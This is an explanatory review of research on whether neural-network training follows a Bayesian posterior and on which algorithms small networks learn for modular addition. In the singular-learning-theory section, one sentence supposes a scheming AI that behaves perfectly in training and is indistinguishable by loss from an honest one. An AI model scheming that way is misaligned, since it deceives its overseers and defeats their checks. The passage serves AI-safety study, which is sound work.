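| Function | Counting functions equally | Guess and check | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 25% | 35.6% | 50% |
| Yes if x₁ = 1 | 25% | 35.6% | 50% |
| Yes unless both inputs are −1 | 25% | 14.4% | 0% |
| Yes unless x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1 | 25% | 14.4% | 0% |

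The last column assumes squared loss with a target output of 1 for "yes" and training until the fit is exact. Training then brings w₂ to zero, so the neuron can only learn a function that ignores x₂.

Guess and check gives the same two most likely functions as gradient descent, whereas counting every function equally does not. But its probabilities are wrong, because it accepted any draw with the right signs, while training made both outputs equal to 1. If we keep only the draws whose outputs are exactly 1, the posterior matches the trained distribution exactly. The same is true for any linear model that gradient descent fits exactly under squared loss.

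### A strong bias towards simple functions

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) applies the same kind of counting to a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. The researchers drew up to 10 billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared.

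Some functions appeared many times, although none would be expected to appear twice if all were equally likely. The frequencies closely followed a law with no adjustable parameters, in which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(88.7r). Under this law, the most common function has a probability of about 1%, and the million most common have a combined probability of about 16%. If the law extends to the rarest functions, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but 10 billion draws are only enough to confirm it over about the first ten.

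The common functions were all simple, meaning that a standard compression method could shorten their tables of outputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this with a result from information theory. Under certain conditions, a random input to a simple map produces a given output with probability at most 2^(−aK + b), where K measures the output's complexity and a and b depend on the map. This is only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare. The single neuron, for example, could not compute the two-input parity function at all.

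A preference for simple functions helps a network generalise if the true function is simple too. But this experiment used untrained networks, so it could not show whether training preserves the preference.

### Comparing trained networks with the posterior

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this directly. They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different random starts, in most experiments stopping each copy when it first classified all the training examples correctly. They recorded how each copy labelled a small test set, usually 100 images, and treated each distinct labelling as a function. With two possible labels per image, 100 images allow 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions for each training set.

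They estimated the posterior using the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide network. They could not do it by sampling random weights and keeping those that fit the data, because random weights almost never fit thousands of examples. For squared loss, they could sample from the Gaussian process's posterior directly. For cross-entropy, the more usual loss in classification, they needed a second approximation, which may have made those results less accurate.

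The main experiment used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, trained on 10,000 handwritten digits to tell odd from even. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and the posterior, and the two probabilities for each function typically agreed to within a factor of ten. In a million samples from each distribution, 913 functions appeared in both. These functions accounted for 97.7% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the posterior. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

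Other experiments also showed a correlation, though it was sometimes weaker. They used convolutional networks trained on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network trained on film reviews, a small dataset of radar measurements, and several variants of SGD.

This agreement has been tested directly over at most six orders of magnitude, because a million samples can reveal only functions with a probability above roughly one in a million. Within the posterior alone, probabilities can vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that they can only conjecture that SGD follows the posterior over that whole range.

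Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so they could estimate the probability of several errors by multiplying the error rates of the individual images. About 100 error rates therefore approximately describe the distribution over 10³⁰ labellings. The agreement between SGD and the posterior shows mainly that the same images are difficult for both, and an unrelated classifier might also misclassify many of them. A network that relied on a shortcut would mislabel a whole group of images together, such as every cow on sand, but this test set contained no such group.

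The learning algorithm mattered more than the main result suggests. With the Adam optimiser and cross-entropy loss, the average error rose from 1.13% to 2.67% as the batch size grew from 32 to 512. Quadrupling the learning rate lowered it to 2.14%. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order effects, which is reasonable for their question of why networks generalise at all, but a factor of more than two matters to someone who wants to know the failure rate.

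The posterior and the optimiser's distribution no longer matched when 20% of the training images had random labels. The posterior's average error was 5.8% and the optimiser's was 13.4%. Functions found by both methods held 99.3% of the posterior probability but only 24.3% of the optimiser's, so the optimiser usually found functions that the other method did not.

Mingard and colleagues explain the success and the failure with an informal argument. Training should also reach a function with a large volume from a large set of starting points. If volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, the optimiser's bias towards particular functions is too weak to change the order. With random labels, the volumes differ less, so the optimiser's bias matters more. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't help much in comparing two functions whose volumes are similar or unknown.

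In a later experiment, the same group deliberately weakened the preference for simple functions (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*). They used the seven-input problem again, with a ten-layer tanh network, and raised the standard deviation of the random weights from 1 to 8. They then trained each network on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested it on the rest. When the target function was simple, the networks with the weaker preference made many more errors.

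Even these networks were biased towards simple functions, the simplest of which were estimated to be about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so a random network was still more likely to compute a complex function than a simple one. At a standard deviation of 1, the two effects nearly cancelled, and a random network was about equally likely to compute a function of any level of complexity. Combining these measured biases with the training data predicted the main trends in the complexity of the functions that SGD learned.

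This is better evidence than a correlation, since the outcome of training changed when the researchers changed the share of weight settings that compute simple functions. However, training also started from the random weights. Larger starting weights can change how a network learns, so the experiment does not prove that the change in this share alone caused the difference.

### Why SGD is not a Bayesian sampler

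*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) states two of the conditions under which SGD samples from a posterior. The noise from the random batches must be equally strong in all directions and at all points, and the loss must not have flat directions at its minimum. Neural networks violate both conditions, because their noise depends on the direction and the current weights, and their loss has many flat directions, along which SGD can get stuck while a Bayesian learner would not.

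Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, use a bowl-shaped loss to show that gradient flow can spread weights very differently from a Bayesian posterior. If the loss has curvature 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and the weights start normally distributed with equal spread in both, then after one unit of time the spread has shrunk by a factor of e¹⁰ in the steep direction and e in the shallow one. The shallow spread is then about 8,000 times the steep one. In a posterior dominated by the data, the ratio would be only √10, or about 3.2.

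Scherlis and Belrose therefore think that the literal hypothesis, that training samples from the posterior, is probably false for real networks. They defend a weaker hypothesis, that training reaches each basin, or low-loss region, with a probability proportional to its volume, even if it distributes the weights wrongly within the basin. If all the weights in a basin compute nearly the same function, errors within it barely affect which function is learned. But solutions do not always form separate basins. In the linear model trained on one cow, they form a single line. Part of the line gives the right answer for the cow on sand and part gives the wrong one, and the weaker hypothesis does not determine which part training will reach.

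*Almost Bayesian* (2025) models SGD as diffusion through a landscape and derives a corrected distribution, in which the posterior is reweighted by how easily SGD can reach each region. This would explain why SGD and the posterior often agree, and why SGD concentrates more heavily on some solutions than the posterior does. But calculating the correction requires knowing how SGD moves, which brings back much of the problem that counting was supposed to avoid.

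### Can random sampling reproduce feature learning?

The posterior in the 2020 experiment came from an infinitely wide network whose kernel does not depend on the labels, so it cannot learn features. Its agreement with SGD may show only that the trained networks did not need to learn many features for these tasks. A defender of counting can reply that the posterior of a finite network is different. In Hanin and Zlokapa's solution for deep linear networks, fitting the data can change what the posterior predicts along input directions missing from the training data. So guess and check can, in principle, reproduce some feature learning if the network is not too wide.

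In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove that width matters in this way. They study how to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements when the table is known to have a simple structure called low rank. For example, in a table with proportional rows, if the first row is 1, 2 and the second begins with 3, the missing number must be 6.

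Alexander and colleagues study a network that multiplies several weight matrices to produce the table. When the layers are very wide, each entry is a sum of many random terms. The entries then behave like independent normal variables, so knowing three gives no information about the fourth. They prove that guess and check gets worse as width grows, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent generalises well on such problems. The result for guess and check holds for a broad class of random weights, including normal ones, and for activation functions such as tanh, but not for ReLU.

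Depth has the opposite effect. For linear networks whose weights are rescaled to keep the size of the product fixed, guess and check provably approaches perfect generalisation as the number of layers grows. A product of many random matrices is close to having rank one, so random weights already tend to produce tables with a simple structure. Counting weight settings can therefore be useless or nearly perfect for the same task, depending on the shape of the network.

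In earlier experiments, guess and check generalised worse than SGD with up to 32 training examples, but estimates on larger datasets supported the volume hypothesis. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tested whether the hypothesis's validity depends on the amount of training data. Pakman and colleagues trained convolutional networks, whose weights could only be +1 or −1, on 30, 300 or 600 images in ten classes.

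Guess and check would have taken far too long even here, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. It flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It favours combinations it has visited less often, so it reaches very rare ones. The table gives the test accuracy of their basic network. "Random" means the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit all the training images.

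| Dataset | Training images | Random | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally shrinks as the dataset grows, which would reconcile the earlier results. The accuracy gap does shrink in percentage points, but it has to as both methods approach 100%. On the digits, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On the clothing images, the ratio fell from about 1.7 to 1.4. So only the clothing results clearly support the idea that the learning algorithm matters less with more data.

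Counting can also take a lot of computation. The longest run on the digits took 645 hours on a workstation with several graphics processors, for a network of about 152,000 two-valued weights and 600 images. Finding out what training produces by training repeatedly would have taken far less computation.

### A trade-off between accuracy and volume

The volume hypothesis in its basic form compares functions that fit the data perfectly. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, also deals with functions that fit imperfectly. In its posterior, a weight setting with an average loss L on n training examples gets a weight of e^(−nL), multiplied by its initial probability. (Here n is the number of examples, not the width of a layer.)

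We compare two regions of weights by adding up this quantity over each region. Suppose the lowest loss in a region is L. Weights whose loss is within about 1/n of L contribute roughly e^(−nL) each, and the rest contribute little. The total is therefore roughly e^(−nL) times the volume of the weights near the lowest loss.

That volume shrinks as n grows, and the local learning coefficient λ measures how fast. If the volume of weights within ε of the best loss is proportional to ε^λ for small ε, then setting ε to 1/n gives a total of about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). The free energy of the region is minus the logarithm of this total:

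F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The posterior favours the region with the lowest free energy. Each unit of difference in free energy between two regions multiplies the odds in favour of the lower-energy one by e. The full formula has another term that grows more slowly than log n, and one that stays bounded.

In an ordinary bowl with d weights, λ is d/2, and flat directions make it smaller. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with the loss a²b², which is the loss of the two-weight network abx trained to output zero. This loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so its minima form a cross. The cross has a λ of ½, while the bowl a² + b² has a λ of 1. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, 5.6% of the settings have a loss below 0.0001 for the cross, compared with 0.008% for the bowl.

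Suppose that a network can tell cows from camels by the background, with an average loss of 0.05 and λ = 2, or by the animal's shape, with an average loss of 0.01 and λ = 10. These numbers are invented, but they show how the formula works:

| Training examples | Free energy, background | Free energy, shape | The posterior favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.2 | 47.1 | background, by 10¹⁴ to 1 |
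| 1,000 | 63.8 | 79.1 | background, by 4 million to 1 |
| 1,457 | 87.4 | 87.4 | neither |
| 2,000 | 115.2 | 96.0 | shape, by 200 million to 1 |

With few examples, the simpler solution (the background) is more likely because it takes up much more volume. The penalty for its extra loss grows with the number of examples, while its advantage in volume grows only with the logarithm of that number, so the more accurate solution (the shape) eventually becomes more likely. The switch is sudden, with the odds going from nine to one for the background to nine to one for the shape between about 1,390 and 1,520 examples.

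But if every training photograph of a cow has grass in it, the background predicts the labels as well as the shape does, and L is the same for both. Which one the posterior favours then depends only on λ, as *Patterning* (2026) notes for algorithms with equal loss. With the coefficients above, the odds in favour of the background would be n⁸ to 1, so more photographs of the same kind would only strengthen the preference for the background. Similarly, a schemer that behaves perfectly in training has the same L as an honest system. We could use the formula to work out which of the two the posterior favours if we could calculate λ for both, but nobody knows how to do that.

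### From pentagons to hexagons

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the formula on a network small enough to calculate λ by hand. The network has to reproduce six input numbers after compressing them into two hidden numbers. Only one input is non-zero at a time, so the network can store all six by giving each its own direction in a plane. In one solution, five of the directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. In another, all six point to the corners of a hexagon.

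The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and λ = 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and λ = 8.5. The hexagon has the higher λ because it fixes three numbers that the pentagon leaves free, and each adds one half to λ. Setting nL + λ log n equal for the two predicts a switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues also included a constant term, because the hexagon needs larger weights, which are rarer under the normal distribution they used for the initial probabilities. This raised the prediction to 601. When they sampled from the posterior, the switch came between 600 and 700 examples.

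This result is impressive because the prediction came from the network's geometry and was not fitted to the samples. However, the constant's large effect is a concern, because singular learning theory provides much less information about the constants than about λ.

Training did not follow the posterior when Chen and colleagues trained networks with SGD on 1,000 examples. The formula favours the hexagon over the pentagon by about 1,700 to 1 at that sample size, yet they saw networks move from squares to pentagons but never from pentagons to hexagons. They suggest that this switch might have a low probability at each step. A barrier of high loss between two solutions could also stop training from moving between them without affecting the posterior.

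They did find a looser connection. In the runs that changed from one shape to another, the loss fell in sudden steps while the estimated λ rose, which suggests that the network became more complex as it became more accurate. They propose that whenever training makes such a switch, the posterior makes the same switch at some number of examples. The reverse does not hold, as the hexagon shows. A developer could use this hypothesis to rule out some changes during training but not to predict which will occur. The researchers started many of the runs near a square to make the changes easier to observe.

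More recent work extends the idea to reinforcement learning and to grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that an agent's shortfall in reward drops rapidly at the same moments as its estimated λ rises. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the free-energy formula to grokking. Neither paper derives what SGD will find, which *Math for AI safety* still lists as a central open question.

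### Does the formula hold for realistic amounts of data?

The free-energy formula describes what happens as n grows without bound. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, a post by a critic who admires much of the theory, argues that for most networks this limit is irrelevant to realistic datasets. Its example is a network with one input, 128 tanh neurons and 256 weights, trained to output zero.

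In theory, λ is exactly 64, because the other 128 weights can take any value when all 128 outgoing weights are zero. The measured λ is far lower because the network's output is a mixture of smooth patterns whose typical sizes shrink very quickly as their detail becomes finer. With n examples, a pattern whose squared size is well below 1/n has no noticeable effect on the loss, so the posterior behaves as though the network had far fewer weights to determine.

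The post argues that in this example the measured λ grows roughly as the square of log n, although the formula treats it as constant. Going from a thousand examples to a million would make the measured λ about four times as large. A sampling experiment was consistent with this growth, but the post warns that such measurements are delicate. The measured λ would reach the true value of 64 only with an astronomically large dataset.

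The critic accepts that free energy matters and that estimates of λ are informative at the scale where they are made, but objects to treating them as the λ of the limiting geometry. The post also makes an exception for very small models, with up to about 20 parameters. The network of pentagons and hexagons has 18 parameters, so the formula's success there is poor evidence that it will work for larger networks.

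A defender can therefore keep the framework and replace the theoretical λ with a measured one. This is a sensible way to study a trained network, but it gives up much of the original aim of predicting what a network will learn, because measuring λ for a solution requires already having that solution, usually from training.

### Measuring the volumes directly

Another way to avoid the limit is to estimate the volume itself. Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained network and ask what share of random initial weights would land in the surrounding region where the network behaves almost identically. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimated that share to be one in 10^360,000,000.

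One method estimates the volume of weight settings that behave much like the trained network. It picks random directions from the trained weights and measures how far one can move in each before the behaviour changes noticeably. Averaging the right power of these distances gives the volume in principle, but most of the volume lies along a few directions where the distance is very large, and random sampling almost never finds them.

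This can produce very large errors. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and the region extends 100 units along half of the axes and 1 unit along the others. Its volume is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times that of a ball of radius 1. But a random direction has components along all the axes, so the short axes typically limit the distance to the region's edge to about 1.4 units. The resulting estimate of the volume ratio is about 10¹⁵⁰, which is about 850 orders of magnitude too small.

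Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often, using statistics that the Adam optimiser already collects. This raised their estimates considerably. Their method is very unlikely to overestimate a volume by much, so higher estimates are better. Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close the estimates are to the true volumes.

The volume estimates reflect some differences in generalisation. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and another to fit its training data while doing badly on a separate set of images. The second network ended with the smaller volume, as the hypothesis predicts for a network that generalises poorly. Its volume was larger than the first network's earlier in training, so the comparison was informative only after the second network had begun to overfit.

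In a less encouraging follow-up, EleutherAI, the research group where both of them worked, trained networks with different activation functions on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Networks with ReLU and GELU neurons had similar volumes, but more of the GELU networks grokked. The researchers had also expected the volumes of untrained networks to shrink with depth and larger weights, but they did not. They concluded that volume did not predict learning behaviour well. Volume therefore failed as a general measure of complexity, but this is only indirect evidence against the volume hypothesis, which compares different functions in the same architecture.

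The precision needed for such a comparison is hard to achieve. For a model like Pythia 31M, an error of one part in a million in the exponent changes the estimated probability by 360 orders of magnitude. Some of the error would cancel in a comparison of two similar models, but nobody knows how much. Each estimate also covers only the region around one weight setting, while the hypothesis requires the total over all the settings that compute the function.

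Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the volume of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. This volume would be almost exactly the probability that SGD produces the behaviour, and comparing it with the volume of the trained region would test the hypothesis properly. But finding out which starting weights lead to the behaviour still requires following the training path.

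## Has theory predicted which algorithm a small network will learn?

Counting weight settings and solving equations for training don't show what steps a trained network uses to reach its answers. On a small enough task, researchers can find those steps by inspecting the weights and check whether a theory predicts them from the training setup. The most studied such task is modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a number p. With p = 12, as on a clock, 5 + 9 = 2.

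The network receives two numbers between 0 and p − 1, scores each of the p possible answers, and outputs the one with the highest score. Each number is usually entered as a list of p digits, all 0 except for a 1 in the position for that number, so nothing in the input shows that 5 lies between 4 and 6. There are only p² possible inputs, or 12,769 when p is 113.

### Memorising first and generalising later

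Researchers often train a network on some of the questions and test it on the rest. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues first reported grokking, the late onset of generalisation, on tasks of this kind.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons on three quarters of the questions for p = 23. Test accuracy fell from 5% to zero as the network began to memorise. Test loss later dropped sharply until about step 10,000, and then test accuracy rose slowly towards 100%.

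Whether a network groks depends on weight decay. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trained networks on 80% of the questions for p = 113 and gave a tenth of these a random label. They changed only the strength of the weight decay:

| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fits all the training labels, including the random ones, and fails the test |
| 0.0001 | Fits almost all the training labels and passes the test |
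| 0.0005 | Passes the test and ignores the random labels |
| 0.001 | Fails to learn |

One number in the training setup therefore decides between four quite different functions.

### Numbers on a circle

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues inspected a small transformer that had grokked modular addition and found that it adds numbers as angles. For addition modulo 12, the number n sits at 30n degrees on a circle, so 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°. The angles add to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2.

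To turn the angle into an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score of cos(30° × (5 + 9 − c)). The score is 1 for c = 2 and 0.87 for the nearest wrong answers, 1 and 3, so the right answer leads by only 0.13. Placing each n at 150n degrees on a second circle widens the lead, because 1 and 3 score −0.87 there while 2 still scores 1. The two scores add up to 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other.

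The two circles have frequencies 1 and 5, so each step from n to n + 1 goes 1/12 of the way round the first circle and 5/12 of the way round the second. In general, the score is a sum of terms cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), one for each frequency k that the network uses. For odd p there are (p − 1)/2 different frequencies, because k and p − k give mirror images of the same circle.

### Deriving the circles from the margin

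Networks can fit all the data with neurons that mix many frequencies, so the data alone don't explain the circles. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) derived the circles from a general principle in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. A network's margin is the smallest amount, across all the questions, by which the right answer's score exceeds the highest wrong answer's score. Larger weights increase this amount, so margins are only comparable between networks whose weights have the same total size. An earlier theorem shows that the network that minimises the loss plus a very weak penalty on the size of the weights has the largest possible margin.

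In Morwani and colleagues' network, each neuron has a weight u for each value of the first number, v for each value of the second and w for each answer. For the numbers a and b, it adds (u_a + v_b)² w_c to the score of answer c. They first replace the smallest lead with the average lead over all questions and wrong answers, because the average is a sum of separate contributions from the neurons. They then split u, v and w into frequencies. Each neuron's contribution is the product of the strengths of u, v and w at each frequency, summed over the frequencies.

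The best neurons have a single frequency, because concentrating strength at one frequency makes this product larger. If u, v and w each have strength 1 at a single frequency, the product is 1. If each divides its strength equally between two frequencies, keeping the sum of squares the same, every strength becomes 0.71. The product at each frequency is then 0.35, and the two add up to only 0.71.

The average lead can exceed the smallest lead, so the proof also requires a network in which the two are equal. A network can achieve this by using every frequency, because the cosines for all the frequencies then add up to (p − 1)/2 for the right answer and −½ for each wrong one, so all the wrong answers tie on every question. Morwani and colleagues show that any network with the largest margin uses every frequency at least once.

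The theorem requires p to be an odd prime and the network to have a squared activation, no bias terms and at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons. The network must also be trained on all p² questions. The penalty is the sum of the cubes of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, whereas ordinary weight decay sums the squares of the weights. Doubling a neuron's weights multiplies both its output and its cubic penalty by eight, so the penalty does not favour any particular way of dividing the output among neurons. A squared penalty would rise only fourfold, which would favour a few large neurons.

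In experiments with p = 71, networks that met these conditions had neurons with almost exactly one frequency each. Their margins approached the predicted maximum of about 0.00046 for weights of total size 1. Networks with ReLU neurons and ordinary weight decay came close to this pattern, with about 90% of a typical neuron's power in one frequency.

The theorem explained circles that Nanda and colleagues had already found. It describes the best possible network but doesn't show that gradient descent reaches it. The dataset contains every question, so all networks that fit it give the same answers. The theorem derives how the network computes those answers and what scores it gives the wrong ones.

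### The order in which frequencies appear

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes how two-layer networks train with squared loss when their weights start close to zero. At first all the neurons are dormant, meaning that their weights are too small to affect the output. Each dormant neuron turns towards the pattern that best matches the remaining error, and eventually one grows large enough to become active. The active neurons then reduce the error as far as they can. The process repeats with the new error and the neurons that are still dormant, so the loss falls in steps.

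For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues replace the single 1 in the input with any pattern of p numbers, and represent n by shifting the pattern n places. The network learns the pattern's strongest frequency first. The minimum time before it learns a frequency is inversely proportional to the cube of that frequency's strength in the pattern, so halving the strength makes this minimum eight times as long.

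They tested this with p = 20 and a pattern made of frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The loss should start at 6.56 and pause at 1.56 and 0.31 before reaching zero, according to their formula. The network learned the frequencies in the predicted order, and a numerical version of the theory matched training closely throughout. The order is a real prediction because one can work it out from the dataset without training anything.

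However, the theory predicts no order for the usual input, a list with a single 1. This input contains every frequency with equal strength, so the random starting weights determine the order. The analysis also assumes that a group of neurons becomes active together. Kunin and colleagues have proved only for diagonal linear networks that their approximation becomes exact for tiny starting weights.

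*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) finds a case where the theory does predict a learning order for the usual input. Its networks combine a sequence of operations, such as rotations and reflections of a square. Matrices of various sizes take the place of frequencies, and the theory predicts that networks learn the smaller ones first. Earlier researchers had suspected this but found it hard to detect. According to the theory, this is because the effect is slight for two operations and grows with the length of the sequence. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the analysis of training from modular addition to every finite group, meaning any finite set of operations that combine and reverse in this way.

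### A lottery inside each neuron

For the usual input, He and colleagues work out how the random starting weights decide. A new neuron contains a mixture of all the frequencies. For each frequency, let α be its strength in the neuron's incoming weights, β its strength in the outgoing weights, and D the angle by which the two waves are out of step. Early in training, while the weights are small,

dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D and dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D,

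and D shrinks towards zero. The frequencies don't affect one another at this stage, but each grows faster as it gets larger, so small leads become big ones. Suppose two frequencies are both in step, with α = √2β, and one starts 10% stronger. By the time it has grown a hundredfold, the other has grown only tenfold. The frequency that starts out strongest and most nearly in step ends up dominating the neuron.

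*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) had already found that frequencies with a larger initial strength and gradient were more likely to survive training. The equations explain this tendency and also give a distribution over which frequencies win. If p is prime, every frequency has the same chance of winning in a given neuron. With p = 23 and 512 neurons, each of the 11 frequencies should therefore win in about 47 neurons, give or take six or seven. With only 20 neurons, one or two frequencies would typically be missing, and the seed would determine which ones. These figures assume the neurons stay independent, which is accurate only while the weights are small.

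He and colleagues did find all 11 frequencies in their wide networks. They also calculated the scores from a network with squared activations that uses every frequency equally and whose waves are in step. For 5 + 9 with p = 23, the scores, up to a common factor, are 10.5 for the right answer, 14; 4.75 for 10 and 18, which are twice 5 and twice 9; and −1 for every other answer. A squared activation is a reasonable stand-in for ReLU here. When the researchers replaced ReLU with x² in a trained network, its accuracy stayed perfect, but replacing ReLU with x³ reduced the accuracy to 3.6%, about the level of guessing.

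He et al. use the same competition to explain grokking. When some questions are missing from the training data, the network first fits the rest with noisy mixtures of frequencies. Weight decay then removes the weaker frequencies from each neuron, and the test loss falls. But they identified these stages by measuring a network during training, and have not derived when a network will grok. Their proofs cover only the complete dataset.

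### Finding the right patterns without looking inside

He and colleagues write the weights in terms of frequencies from the start, because earlier inspection had shown that frequencies matter. Wang and colleagues start from the data instead of relying on this finding. For each value of the first number, they tabulate how often each second number occurs with each answer. In modular addition, each table represents a shift of the numbers around a circle. Waves are the patterns that every shift leaves unchanged except in phase. Near the start of training, these patterns grow almost independently, so the frequencies follow from the data alone.

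The same method works for XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. Its tables preserve a different set of patterns, whose values are +1 or −1 depending on whether certain binary digits contain an even or odd number of ones. Wang and colleagues trained a network on XOR for the numbers from 0 to 63, and the neurons that grew took on these patterns. This is the clearest case of a theory that gives the form of the weights for a new task. Morwani and colleagues' theorem for general groups also covers XOR and implies the same patterns.

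To test predictions for individual neurons, Wang and colleagues ran their simplified equations and a real network from the same starting weights, with p = 7 and 50 neurons. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted the right one for 93% of these. The test is easier than it sounds, since p = 7 allows only three frequencies and a guess would be right a third of the time. Making a prediction also requires following the equations step by step, so they amount to a simulation of training that takes less compute.

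The leading term in these equations depends on the second derivative of the activation function at zero. For tanh this derivative is zero, which explains why tanh networks did very badly on the test questions. ReLU networks did well, but the derivation doesn't apply to them because ReLU has a corner at zero. Wang and colleagues don't claim their approximation holds throughout training.

### Clock or pizza?

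These derivations all concern networks that add the signals from the two numbers before applying an activation function. A transformer also has attention, which controls how much each part of the input contributes and can in effect multiply signals. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that attention can change which algorithm the network learns. With p = 59, a standard one-layer transformer learned to add angles, a method they call the clock, while a transformer with constant attention learned a different method, the pizza.

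The pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers. For 5 and 9 on the 12-hour circle, the midpoint is at 210°, halfway from the centre to the edge. Doubling the angle gives 420°, which again points to 2. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices. This method needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute, whereas the clock algorithm needs multiplication.

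The pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is the centre, which has no direction. No two numbers are exactly opposite when p is odd, but nearly opposite ones still give a weak signal. In a formula, the pizza's score is the clock's score times |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, which is ½ for 5 and 9. Zhong and colleagues could therefore tell the two methods apart from the scores alone:

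| Measurement | Constant attention (pizza) | Standard attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance: near 0 if the right answer's score depends only on a − b | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetry: how similarly the two inputs affect a score | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

For each of the main circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. That network relied mainly on three of the 29 possible frequencies. It would use all 29 if the margin theorem applied, but the theorem does not cover transformers or ordinary weight decay.

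Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers with attention ranging from constant to standard and widths from 32 to 512. As attention strength increased, the learned algorithm changed from the pizza to the clock, and in wider networks this change happened at a higher attention strength. They suggest that extra width helps the layers that carry out the pizza more than it helps attention. This is plausible, but they located the boundary by training networks and classifying the results, and no theory had predicted where it would be. Some networks near the boundary may combine both methods, and the initialisation can also affect which one a network learns.

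The boundary also describes only a minority of networks. Of the one-layer transformers, 34.31% placed the numbers on clean circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two, three or four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed study of these for later.

Changing the learning algorithm does not seem to have the same effect as changing attention. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 for every seed of every learning rule tested, far from the range for the pizza algorithm. However, one trained network relied on more frequencies than the reference network.

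Other researchers doubt that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) interprets both as approximate forms of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for recovering a number from its remainders. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues studied groups of neurons instead of single ones, and concluded that transformers with constant attention and those with trainable attention use the same algorithm.

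The disagreement is partly about how much detail should count as part of an algorithm. A theory of learned functions could avoid it by predicting the networks' scores. These scores depended on a − b much more in one of Zhong and colleagues' networks than in the other.

### Tiny networks that nobody can fully describe

Modular addition may be an unusually favourable case, because its symmetry supplies a natural set of patterns. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. In the family ARC has studied most, each network reads a sequence of numbers one at a time and then has to report the position of the second largest.

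ARC tests its understanding of a network by trying to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights, again aiming to be as accurate as random sampling with the same compute. For a full understanding, ARC also requires that the explanation rely on no more bits of unexplained coincidence than training needed to select the weights.

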